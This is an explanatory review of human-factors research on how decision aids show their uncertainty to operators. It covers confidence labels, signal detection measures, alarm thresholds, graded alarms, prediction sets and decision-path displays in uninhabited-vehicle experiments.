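# How decision aids show their uncertainty to operators: thresholds, decision paths, conflict resolution and numeric confidence

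## What an operator needs to know when a decision aid may be wrong

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a warning, a diagnosis or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Examples include cockpit collision alarms and software that suggests a diagnosis from a scan. The operator is the person who uses the aid and is responsible for the decision. No decision aid is always right, so the operator must also judge when to follow its advice. Designers can make that judgement easier by displaying how uncertain the advice is. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested such displays since at least 1990, with mixed results.

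*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which an operator must send one of two uninhabited vehicles (aircraft, boats or ground vehicles) to a search area. An aid compares the two on travel time, fuel and how easily outsiders could discover them. It weights these factors by their importance to the mission, corrects for conditions such as rain along the path, and recommends one vehicle as Plan A. The operator has 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle, Plan B. The aid recommends the better vehicle in 75% of missions. In the other 25%, it leaves out a relevant condition, miscalculates a condition's effect, or does both.

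That 75% is the aid's reliability, the share of all cases in which it is right. The operator can do little with it on a particular mission. Suppose that speed matters most, and the aid recommends the ground vehicle because it estimates 12 minutes for the ground vehicle and 14 for the aircraft. It has missed a stretch of rain that will add five minutes to the ground vehicle's trip. The aid's reliability is still 75%, as it was on the last mission, when the sky was clear. An operator who knows only this figure does best to accept every recommendation, including the wrong ones. Rejecting a quarter of the recommendations at random, to match the error rate, is worse because the operator is then right on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 63%, of missions. To do better than 75%, the operator needs information that differs between the missions on which the aid is right and those on which it is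 wrong.

### Reliability, confidence and calibration

Confidence, the aid's own estimate of how likely its advice is to be right in a given case, is information of that sort. About half the participants in the vehicle experiment saw it as a label, "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and the experimenters taught them that the labels meant 90% and 60%. The two labels came up about equally often, so in 100 missions the aid would be right in about 45 of the 50 with the higher label and 30 of the 50 with the lower one. The total is still 75, but the operator now knows that most of the errors fall under the lower label.

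These labels are calibrated, which means that confidence matches results. For example, about 90% of the cases marked 90% turn out right. If the aid had been right in only 35 of the 50 "highly confident" missions, the label would have encouraged the operator to accept too much. Calibration alone is not enough, because an aid that showed "75%" on every mission would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the operator tell one mission from another.

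A calibrated label does not always change what the operator should do. With two vehicles, equally costly errors and no other information, the operator should take Plan A whenever its chance of being right is above the decision threshold of 50%, and Plan B otherwise. Both 90% and 60% are above that threshold, so an operator who reads only the label should accept the aid's advice every time, which again gives 75% accuracy. The label can help only if it prompts the operator to check the aid's work on the 60% missions and checking catches errors. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots an aid for decisions about ice on the aircraft. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that this aid was right in 89% of high-confidence cases and 25% of low-confidence ones, so a pilot could do better by going against low-confidence advice without checking anything. Experiments on "confidence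 displays" can therefore differ in whether the label alone should change the operator's decision, regardless of how the display is designed.

### Where the uncertainty enters

A confidence figure shows the operator how much doubt there is, but not where it comes from. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the National Academies' review of research on people working with AI systems, adopts a scheme that identifies four sources of uncertainty. The scheme comes from the human-factors specialists Mica Endsley and Debra Jones, whose book *Designing for Situation Awareness* still has a chapter on confidence and uncertainty in its third edition (2025). The table applies the scheme to the two vehicles.

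| Where uncertainty enters | What it consists of | In the vehicle example | What a display could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Missing, late, noisy or conflicting readings; doubtful sensors | The rain report is two hours old | Age and source of each reading, with a mark for its reliability |
| Interpretation | The methods by which the aid combines and classifies the data | The aid leaves the rain out of the ground vehicle's score | The factors it counted, their weights and the resulting scores |
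| Projection | Forecasts from the present situation and a model of how it changes | The rain may spread before the vehicle arrives | A range of arrival times instead of one |
| Chosen action | The chance that the action brings the desired result | Even the better vehicle may arrive too late | The chance of success under each plan |

Atoyan, Robert and Duquet (2011), in *Uncertainties in complex dynamic environments*, use slightly different categories and add the operator's own uncertainty.

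The distinction matters because a display that deals with one source may be useless against another. An aid that has missed the rain cannot lower its confidence to account for it, so it may report 90% and be wrong. The National Academies highlight the risk that a system may be near the limits of its competence and unable to detect them. A list of the factors the aid included gives the operator a chance to notice that rain is missing. A note that fog may slow one vehicle identifies a source of doubt, but the operator still has to work out how likely the whole recommendation is to be wrong.

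Designers have tried several strategies. A graded alarm sorts cases into more than two levels, for instance with a green, amber or red mark beside Plan A, and the designer has to set the cut-offs between the colours. A decision path shows the inputs, weights and steps behind the advice, perhaps with a bar for each vehicle's travel time and a rain symbol above the bar that the rain has lengthened. A display of the automation mode shows which goals and rules are in force and where they may fail. For example, it might show that the aid is now ranking by speed and has no weather data for the coast. If the two vehicles' paths would bring them too close together, a conflict resolution display gives a resolution advisory, such as a turn for one of them, and shows the distance that the turn would leave between them. Numeric confidence puts a figure such as 90% next to Plan A.

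### The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model

Most of these strategies are forms of transparency, which is the extent to which a display lets the operator see what the automation is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Many experiments on transparency start from one model. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set it out for the US Army Research Laboratory. They borrowed its shape from Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Their own three levels describe what the operator should be able to see of an "agent", meaning software or a robot that acts with some independence:

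- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. In the example: send the ground vehicle.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints that the agent took into account: the ground vehicle is faster, speed has the greatest weight, and there is no rain on the path.
- Level 3 is the projected outcome, with its likelihood of success or failure and any uncertainty about it: arrival in 12 to 17 minutes.

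In Endsley's account, each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues do not require displays to follow this order. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning. Experimenters have nevertheless tended to add the levels in order, comparing displays that show Level 1 with displays that show Levels 1 and 2, or all three.

*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) restates the model's levels as the agent's plan, its logic and its expected outcomes, and places uncertainty in Level 3. In Endsley and Jones's scheme, uncertainty also arises earlier, in the data and in their interpretation. When an experimenter adds "Level 3" to a display, participants may therefore receive a forecast, a statement of uncertainty, or both, and an improvement in their decisions could come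 from either. The vehicle experiment has a similar limit. Its low-transparency display corresponded roughly to Level 1 and its high-transparency display to all three levels, so a difference between them cannot be attributed to the reasoning alone or to the projection alone.

Cha and colleagues report that in three lines of Army research, situation awareness and performance improved with added levels, as the model predicts. Statements of uncertainty mattered more when people used an aid to plan missions for several vehicles than when they worked with a small robot that supports a squad of soldiers. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, and suggested that having the aid calculate the chances of success could offset part of the increase. The studies that the National Academies reviewed do not settle whether workload rises. Most found no increase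 in perceived workload with greater transparency, but one found an increase when the display added information about uncertainty.

### How researchers score the use of an aid

Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and rejecting it is disuse. Accepting wrong advice is misuse, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. Chen and colleagues list a fifth outcome, in which the operator rightly rejects the aid's advice but then picks another wrong answer. This can't happen in the vehicle task, because an operator who rejects Plan A gets Plan B.

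Two rates summarise the results. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. (In studies of alarms, the hit rate usually means the share of real dangers that someone detects.) Both rates are needed because an operator who accepts all advice has a perfect hit rate but a correct rejection rate of zero.

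Signal detection theory measures an operator's ability to tell good plans from bad ones separately from the operator's tendency to accept plans. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. On each vehicle mission, the operator forms an impression of how good Plan A looks. The impression tends to be stronger when Plan A is the better plan, but it varies, so some bad plans look better than some good ones. The operator accepts Plan A whenever the impression exceeds a certain criterion. A lower criterion brings more hits but also more misuse. The only way to increase hits and reduce misuse at once is to make good and bad plans look more different, which a display of uncertainty ought to do.

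Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression of a good plan and that of a bad one, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the operator's criterion from the neutral point midway between those averages. With H for the hit rate and F for the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts (one minus the correct rejection rate), the formulas are:

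d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0. If an operator has a hit rate of 0.85 and a correct rejection rate of 0.60, then F is 0.40, z(H) is 1.036 and z(F) is −0.253. This gives a d′ of about 1.29 and a c of about −0.39. A d′ of zero would mean the operator cannot tell good advice from bad. The negative c means this operator leans towards agreeing. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning. If the aid is 75% reliable, the operator decides correctly in 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.60 of cases, or 79%, which is four points better than accepting all of the aid's advice.

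Both measures assume that the operator's impressions of good and bad plans follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as especially doubtful. When the spreads differ, d′ shifts with the operator's leaning even if the overlap between good and bad plans stays the same. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so researchers commonly replace it with a value slightly above 0 or below 1. In an experiment with only a few cases of wrong advice, that adjustment can change the result noticeably.

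### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

A display is not necessarily better because people trust the aid more or follow it more often, as the formulas show. The table compares four operators who use the same 75% reliable aid.

| Operator | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | Agrees with the aid | Decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 74% | 79% |
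| Accepts 74% of advice at random | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | 74% | 62% |
| Same d′ as the example, readier to agree | 0.93 | 0.42 | 1.29 | 85% | 80% |
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 75% |

The first two operators agree with the aid equally often, but their rates of correct decisions differ by 17 percentage points. The third agrees more often than the first and gains one point in correct decisions, but accepts 58% of the wrong advice instead of 40%. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm each type of error does. If accepting a bad plan does three times the harm of rejecting a good one, an operator with this d′ and this aid does best by leaning toward neither accepting nor rejecting. That operator should accept about 74% of the correct advice and reject about 74% of the wrong advice. This does less harm than accepting everything, even though it produces fewer correct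 decisions, at 74% of cases.

Agreement is also a flawed measure of reliance, because people often agree with an aid after reaching the same answer themselves. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, such cases don't show whether someone relied on the aid. Many experimenters therefore ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice, then look at what they do when the two differ. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it contradicted people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

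The second figure is weak evidence of good judgement, because these people mostly kept their own answer whether or not the advice was right. On average they accepted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. Putting those rates into the formulas gives a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly 0.63, which means weak discrimination and a strong leaning against the aid. Berger and colleagues also tried a procedure without advice, in which a second person, working unaided, settled each disagreement between the AI and the first person. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Overall accuracy was still about 4.5 percentage points higher than with advice, since the AI was right in most disagreements. More agreement with the AI would have helped these people, because it was usually right and they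 resisted it, but would harm an operator who already accepts nearly everything.

Trust is an even less direct measure of performance, because it is an attitude and the operator's choices are behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice, and they argue that trust ratings are no substitute for such measures. *Transparent systems, opaque results* gave people an aid for collision problems in two experiments, and found a fairly low correlation between trust and compliance in both. In the vehicle experiment, the more detailed display raised trust and the hit rate, but participants did not reject more of the wrong advice. An operator should trust an aid less if its display reveals that it is unreliable, and Chen and colleagues warned in 2014 against expecting trust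 to rise with transparency.

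## Thresholds: graded alarms, traffic lights and cut-offs

Most warning systems start from a continuous estimate, such as how closely two aircraft will pass or how likely a part is to be faulty. The operator usually sees a coarser signal, often a red or green light. The threshold is the value of the estimate at which the light changes. Safe and dangerous cases can produce the same estimate, so no threshold separates them perfectly. A system that needs less evidence to raise an alarm detects more dangers but also gives more false alarms. An operator deciding whether to accept advice faces the same trade-off, but the designer of an alarm sets the threshold in advance for every case.

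### The cost rule

The best threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does. Let p be the probability of danger in a particular case, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. A warning is a mistake only when there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Silence is a mistake only when there is danger, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Warning is the cheaper choice when

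(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_M

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally harmful, the system should warn whenever danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, it should warn whenever the probability of danger is above 5%.

The rule can therefore justify a very low threshold, and designers in safety-related industries usually choose one. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach. But the rule assumes that the operator acts on every warning. People who have experienced many false alarms respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. A false alarm therefore does harm beyond the interruption, because it weakens the response to later true alarms.

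### Why most alarms can be false

When danger is rare, most of an alarm's warnings can be false even if the alarm is accurate by ordinary standards. Suppose danger is present in 2% of cases, and the alarm detects 95% of dangers and goes off in 5% of safe cases. The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases.

| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
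| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms are true, or about 28%. This share is the alarm's positive predictive value. It is low because safe cases far outnumber dangerous ones, so false alarms on just 5% of the safe cases outnumber the true alarms. The designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to below 2% to make half of the alarms true at the same detection rate. Silence is a reliable sign of safety here, since only about one silent case in 930 is dangerous.

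By the cost rule, a 28% chance of danger still justifies acting on this alarm if a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. In many workplaces, the ratio is far higher. However, an operator who finds that seven in every ten alarms are false may stop acting on any of them.

### Moving the threshold of a cockpit traffic alert

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) compared two alert thresholds in a simulated cockpit. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, a stand-in for flying the aircraft, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles of their own. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and an imperfect alert warned of predicted conflicts. Twelve pilots had a neutral threshold, which produced as many misses as false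 alarms, and twelve others had a lower one, which produced four times as many false alarms as misses.

Lowering the threshold could reduce the pilots' compliance, meaning how readily they act when the alert goes off, because more alerts are false. It could also increase their reliance, meaning how much they leave the traffic display alone while the alert is silent, because silence is now more trustworthy. The table gives the alert's record with two levels, followed by the pilots' average results.

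| | Neutral threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts the alert detected | 36 of 46 | 42 of 46 |
| Safe aircraft that set it off | 10 of 34 | 16 of 34 |
| Share of alerts that were true | 78% | 72% |
| Pilots' sensitivity to conflicts (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Error on the cursor task | 273.7 | 244.7 |

Wickens and Colcombe conclude that pilots complied less as false alerts increased, but their evidence is mixed. Average response times did not differ reliably between the thresholds. Pilots were about a second slower with the low threshold when the cursor task was easy, and there was weaker evidence that they were also slower with it when alerts had three levels. With two-level alerts, however, a separate analysis of response times suggested greater compliance at the low threshold.

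The improvement in performance is clearer. Pilots distinguished conflicts from safe passes much better with the low threshold and made about 11% less error on the cursor task, which fits the idea that they could leave the traffic display unattended for longer. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the gain in discrimination (d′), since the alert had become only slightly more sensitive. Slower responses may have helped by giving each conflict more time to develop. The experiment also compared two small, separate groups of pilots. About seven in ten alerts were true even with the low threshold, so the experiment does not show what happens when most alerts are false. Colcombe's dissertation, which covers four experiments with this kind of display, reports the opposite effect on the other task, with more false alarms leading to more tracking error and poorer working memory.

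The pilots also tried a graded alert, with amber for aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, just inside or just outside the limit. It brought no general benefit, and with the neutral threshold, error on the cursor task was higher with three alert levels than with two (282 against 265). The amber signal may have been a poor test of grading, since it marked the hardest cases and the pilots still had to judge those themselves.

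### Graded alarms in a simulated chemical plant

Results were better when the levels directly represented different likelihoods of a fault. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, gave 60 people two jobs in a simulated chemical plant. One was to order chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing in the answer. The other was to decide whether to repair containers of the finished product, with an alarm that checked each one. Half the participants had a two-level alarm, green or red, and 43% of its red alerts were true. For the other half, the same alarm divided its alerts into amber warnings, of which 29% were true, and red alarms, of which 88% were true.

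Participants with the two-level alarm repaired about 70% of the containers that it marked red. Those with the graded alarm repaired 99% of the red ones and 31% of the amber ones, made fewer wrong decisions and completed more orders. Some participants could also open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Among these participants, the two-level group checked 92% of its alarms, while the graded group checked 92% of amber warnings but only 37% of red alarms. Checking reduced wrong decisions so much that the two groups no longer differed in how many they made, but the graded group still completed more orders.

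*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) then compared alarms with two, three and four levels with 44 students, who could not check the containers. All three alarms gave the same 68 alerts in 100 containers and differed only in how they divided those alerts into levels. The students knew how often each colour was right.

| Alarm | Signal | Alerts | Share that were true | Containers repaired |
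|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Both graded alarms led to fewer wrong decisions than the two-level alarm, and four levels did better than three. The gain can be estimated from the table, because a student who saw only the colour could not tell true alerts from false ones within a level. By this estimate, the two-level alarm would lead to about 22 unnecessary repairs and 14 missed faults, the three-level alarm to about 11 and 13, and the four-level alarm to about 9 and 10. Wiczorek and colleagues found a significant reduction in unnecessary repairs but not in misses, which matter more for safety.

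The penalties help to explain these results. Students lost two points for each unnecessary repair and each missed fault, so they should have repaired a container only if it was more likely than not to be faulty. Only 43% of the two-level alarm's alerts were true, so the best policy was to ignore the alarm. That would have produced 30 errors, one for each faulty container, whereas the students made about 36. With three levels, the best policy was to repair the red containers and ignore the yellow ones, which would have produced 18 errors. With four levels, the minimum was also 18, because amber containers had an even chance of being faulty. The fourth level therefore brought the students closer to the best possible result but could not improve that result.

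A two-level alarm with a higher threshold could have done as well. If it had gone off only for the containers marked red or amber in the four-level version, a student who obeyed it would also have made 18 errors. Wiczorek and colleagues raise this explanation because the students treated yellow almost like green. The experiment shows that a graded alarm is better than a two-level alarm whose threshold is too low for the costs involved, but it does not separate the effect of the number of levels from the effect of where the cut-offs are placed. Going beyond four levels seems to add little. *The more the better* compared three, four and five levels and found more correct decisions with four or five than with three, but no difference between four and five.

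In a real plant, a missed fault might cost five times as much as an unnecessary repair. The cut-off for repair would then be a fault probability of 1/6, or about 17%, and even the yellow containers, at 18%, would be worth repairing. The students repaired one in 34 of them. A graded alarm moves the cry-wolf effect to its lower levels, which is useful only if operators are right to ignore those levels.

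The effect on the other job also varied. Wiczorek and Manzey found more completed orders with the graded alarm, but Wiczorek and colleagues found no difference. They suggest this was because the later two-level group responded to fewer alarms, about 55% instead of 70%, which left them more time for ordering. If so, a graded alarm saves time only for people who would otherwise have responded to many false alarms.

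### Traffic lights against decimals

When an aid ranks several options, a designer can give each one a colour or a number. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared the two with 104 people who played customer service agents for a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each customer's email, a simulated AI system ranked eight prepared replies by how likely they were to fit. Beside the replies, 51 participants saw a traffic light and the other 53 saw decimals such as 0.57. The researchers told both groups that the top-ranked reply was right 80% of the time. It was wrong on two of the ten emails, and in both cases the correct reply ranked second.

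The group shown traffic lights answered 91% correctly overall and the group shown decimals 92%, but the two groups differed significantly on three emails.

| Email | Scores of the top two replies | Their traffic lights | Correct with traffic lights | Correct with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Not given | Not given | 41 of 51 | 51 of 53 |
| VI | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 43 of 51 | 51 of 53 |
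| IX | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 45 of 51 | 35 of 53 |

Markus and colleagues say the aid was wrong on emails IV and IX, but they explain the results using the scores for VI and IX. The counts cannot show whether the aid was wrong on IV or VI, because the decimals group did better on both. The explanation makes sense only if the aid was wrong on VI.

On that reading, both differences come from where the colour thresholds were set. On email IX, the two best replies got the same colour, so the traffic-light group had to compare the replies themselves, while the decimals made the wrong reply look better. On email VI, a threshold lay between the two scores, and the correct reply got a red light. Some participants seem to have ruled it out because it was red, whereas nearly everyone in the decimals group chose it despite its score of 0.24.

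One email of each kind is too little evidence for choosing between the displays. If the scores were calibrated, a reply marked 0.57 would be right more often than one marked 0.43. Hiding the difference helped on email IX because the aid happened to be wrong, but it could do harm over many similar emails. All participants saw the emails in the same order, and the researchers did not vary which emails had wrong advice, so an email's difficulty could have affected the results. Markus and colleagues tested each email separately, and the smallest p-value, 0.007, missed the 0.005 threshold that a standard correction for ten tests would set. No group saw the ranking without scores or colours, so the experiment does not show whether either display was better than none. Workload was slightly higher with traffic lights (32 against 27 on a 100-point scale), but the difference was not significant.

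### Distance from the threshold: closing a school for snow

A plain estimate, unlike a colour, lets the operator see how close it is to the threshold. Short's master's thesis, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (2026), examined how people use that information. Participants advised a school to close if they expected at least six inches of snow the next day. They saw a forecast in inches, made their choice and then learned how much snow had fallen. The forecast was on the correct side of the six-inch threshold in 70% or 90% of cases, depending on the group. Each participant made ten decisions with the forecast alone and ten with the forecast plus symbols for the weather data behind it, such as temperature and humidity.

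Two experiments tested these symbols, with 208 and 163 participants. In Experiment 1 the symbols always agreed with the forecast, as if the weather had been unpredictable. In Experiment 2 they agreed with the snow that actually fell, as if the forecaster had miscalculated, so a careful reader could in principle catch the errors. The symbols reduced accuracy in Experiment 1 and did not improve it in Experiment 2, where participants went against the forecast more often when they had the symbols but did not pick the right occasions often enough to gain from it. Short had not explained how the number of symbols pointing to heavy snow translated into inches, and several participants found the symbols confusing. Even so, about four in five preferred forecasts that included them.

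The distance of the forecast from six inches had a much stronger effect on behaviour. Short's statistical model implies that each additional inch multiplied the odds of following the forecast by about two and a half in Experiment 1 and roughly three in Experiment 2. Trust ratings rose by only about a tenth of a point per inch on a six-point scale. Participants therefore followed safe forecasts more readily than doubtful ones, though their trust ratings differed little.

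Accuracy also rose with distance, but the design partly guaranteed this. Short's list of the 40 forecasts in Experiment 1 shows where the errors were.

| Distance of the forecast from six inches | Forecasts | On the wrong side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 inches | 7 | 3 |
| 1 inch | 14 | 2 |
| 2 inches | 10 | 3 |
| 3 inches or more | 9 | 0 |

Forecasts more than two inches from the threshold were always right, so participants who followed them could not make a mistake. At two inches or less, distance was a poor guide to accuracy, since forecasts two inches away were wrong more often than forecasts one inch away. Even at the six-inch threshold itself, four of the seven forecasts were right. Participants had reason to doubt a forecast near the threshold, but going against it improved their chance of a correct decision only if they had other evidence. This may help explain why participants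 with the 90% reliable forecaster were right less often than the forecaster was.

Short also argues that people relied too much on the less reliable forecaster, because they followed it more than 80% of the time although it was right only 70% of the time. But people who cannot tell which forecasts are wrong do best to follow all of them, as with the vehicle aid. A better reason to depart from a forecast near the threshold would be that one kind of error does more harm than the other. For example, if opening a school in heavy snow does more harm than closing it unnecessarily, a five-inch forecast with a margin of error of two inches may justify closing. Participants in these experiments had no such difference to consider.

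### Withholding advice below a set confidence

A designer can also have the aid show advice only when its confidence is above a cut-off. Suppose the vehicle aid described earlier withholds its recommendation on the 50 missions in 100 that it would mark 60%. The operator accepts its advice on the other 50, and 45 of those recommendations are right. An operator who can get 70% of the withheld missions right alone will be correct 80 times in 100, five more than by accepting all the advice. An operator who gets only half of them right will be correct 70 times, five fewer than by accepting all the advice.

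A cut-off that withholds low-confidence advice gives better results than accepting all advice only if operators, working alone, do better on the withheld cases than the aid would have. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this, because cases that are difficult for the aid may be difficult for people too. The cut-off prevents operators from misusing the advice below it, but it also removes correct advice they could have used. An operator who can combine weak advice with other evidence may do better with advice marked as low confidence than with no advice.

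In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 participants worked through 12 descriptions of medical emergencies: three without AI support, three with information organised by a simulated aid, and six with both that information and a recommendation. This comparison can show what a recommendation adds, but not where to set a confidence cut-off, because the researchers did not use confidence to decide when to show a recommendation. *No Need for Learning to Defer* (2025) belongs to research on algorithms that assign each case to either a model or a human expert. This takes people out of the decisions on which the model is confident, whereas a decision aid leaves every decision to the operator.

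### Prediction sets

Instead of withholding uncertain advice, an aid can offer more than one answer. A prediction set is a list of options that should contain the correct one in a promised share of cases, known as the coverage. When the model is confident, the list may have a single entry, and when it is unsure, the list grows. The usual way to build such sets is conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with an existing model and does not require retraining. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* applies it to the diagnosis of skin lesions. For a promised coverage of 90%, the steps are as follows:

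1. Set aside some cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. The skin-lesion study used about 500.
2. Give each of these cases a score for how badly the model's output fits the true answer. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one about 90% of the way up as the cut-off. With 500 cases this is the 451st, because the method takes 90% of 501, one more than the number of cases, and rounds up.
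4. For each new case, score every possible answer in the same way and list all those at or below the cut-off.

If the 451st score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives four diagnoses 57%, 28%, 10% and 5%, the operator sees the first two. If it gives one diagnosis 93%, the operator sees only that one. Promising higher coverage lowers the probability cut-off and makes the sets larger. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes this as hedging the prediction by offering more options.

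The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over cases like those used to set the cut-off, so the chance that a particular set contains the right answer may not be 90%. Coverage may be much lower for rare conditions than for common ones. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels that several experts had given to the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably covered the true class but often included unlikely classes too.

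How much these extra options matter depends on the operator. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two decision makers. One is an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is in the set, so accuracy equals coverage and larger sets do no harm. The other picks from the set at random, so each added option lowers the chance of choosing correctly. Real operators fall between the two, and a longer list takes them more time to read.

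The best direct evidence comes from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), an experiment with 450 paid participants. Each worked on one of three classification tasks with no help, a fixed-length list of the model's top answers, or a conformal set, whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. There were 50 people in each combination of task and display. The fixed lists improved accuracy on most tasks, and the conformal sets improved it further on all three, by a medium-sized margin of 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. Both kinds of list had the same coverage, so the advantage must come from the conformal sets being shorter on average, from their length showing how uncertain the model was, or from both. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Participants with conformal sets were also the fastest on two tasks, but on the third, emotion labelling, people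 without any list were fastest.

A designer must also decide whether the operator may choose an answer outside the set. *No Need for Learning to Defer* notes that much of the research restricts people to the listed options, which prevents some of their mistakes. But with 90% coverage, the right answer is missing in about one case in ten, and an operator who must choose from the list will then be wrong. Some of these are cases the operator would have got right without help, an outcome researchers call counterfactual harm. An operator who can override the set can correctly reject it, but can also make the errors that the restriction prevented.

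More recent work has extended the method to groups of people. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, used prediction sets to choose which experts' answers to combine for each image. This classified images more accurately than simpler ways of choosing the experts. The study was a simulation using labels that people had already given to two image collections, so it does not show how they would have responded to seeing the sets. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against using any single experiment to decide which coverage level or algorithm works best for people in general. The coverage guarantee applies only to the sets, so an operator's accuracy with them has to be measured separately.

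## Decision paths: showing how an aid chose between uninhabited vehicles

A decision path accompanies a single recommendation and lets the operator check how the aid reached it, whereas a prediction set leaves the operator to choose among several answers. Much of the evidence on decision paths comes from the task described at the start, choosing between two uninhabited vehicles, which a group at the University of Western Australia has used in a series of experiments.

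### One mission on the display

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes the display, which has a map of the search area, the two vehicles and the path each would take. Each vehicle's scores for time to the destination, discoverability and fuel consumption appear beside it, and a lower score is better on all three. The weights of the scores change from mission to mission. Four yellow symbols on the map stand for environmental factors such as thunderstorms. Each symbol has a letter for the score it affects and a number for the size of the effect. A factor counts only if its symbol lies on a vehicle's path.

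In one of their examples, time has a weight of 20%, and discoverability and fuel have 40% each. The aid recommends the ground vehicle as Plan A. One factor adds 14 minutes to the aircraft's trip. The scores in the table are invented to fill in the rest of the example.

| | Weight | Ground vehicle | Aircraft | Better vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 20% | 42 | 30 + 14 = 44 | Ground vehicle |
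| Discoverability | 40% | 45 | 50 − 15 = 35 | Aircraft |
| Fuel consumption | 40% | 20 + 6 = 26 | 38 | Ground vehicle |

To find the better plan, the operator adds up the weights of the scores on which each vehicle is ahead. The ground vehicle has 20% + 40% = 60% and the aircraft has 40%, so Plan A is correct. The size of each lead doesn't matter.

The experimenters vary how much of this working the operator sees. The least detailed display shows only the weights, with larger rows for heavier weights. A fuller version adds a bar for each final score. The most detailed version also shows, above each bar, a symbol for every factor the aid counted and the number added or subtracted for it.

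Suppose the aid mistakenly adds 10 minutes for the thunderstorm instead of 14. The aircraft's time becomes 40 minutes, which beats the ground vehicle's 42, so the aircraft gets the 20% weight for time and the aid wrongly recommends it. On the most detailed display, the operator can see +10 above the bar and +14 on the map. If the display shows only final scores, the operator sees 40 and has to add the map's 30 and 14 to find that the time should be 44.

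The aid could instead get the time right but miss the factor that lowers the aircraft's discoverability. That score then stays at 50, so the ground vehicle seems better on all three measures. The most detailed display has no symbol above the discoverability bar, although the map has one on the aircraft's path. The recommendation is still correct, so an operator who rejects advice at the first sign of a mistake will choose the wrong vehicle. The researchers include harmless errors like this one to discourage that habit.

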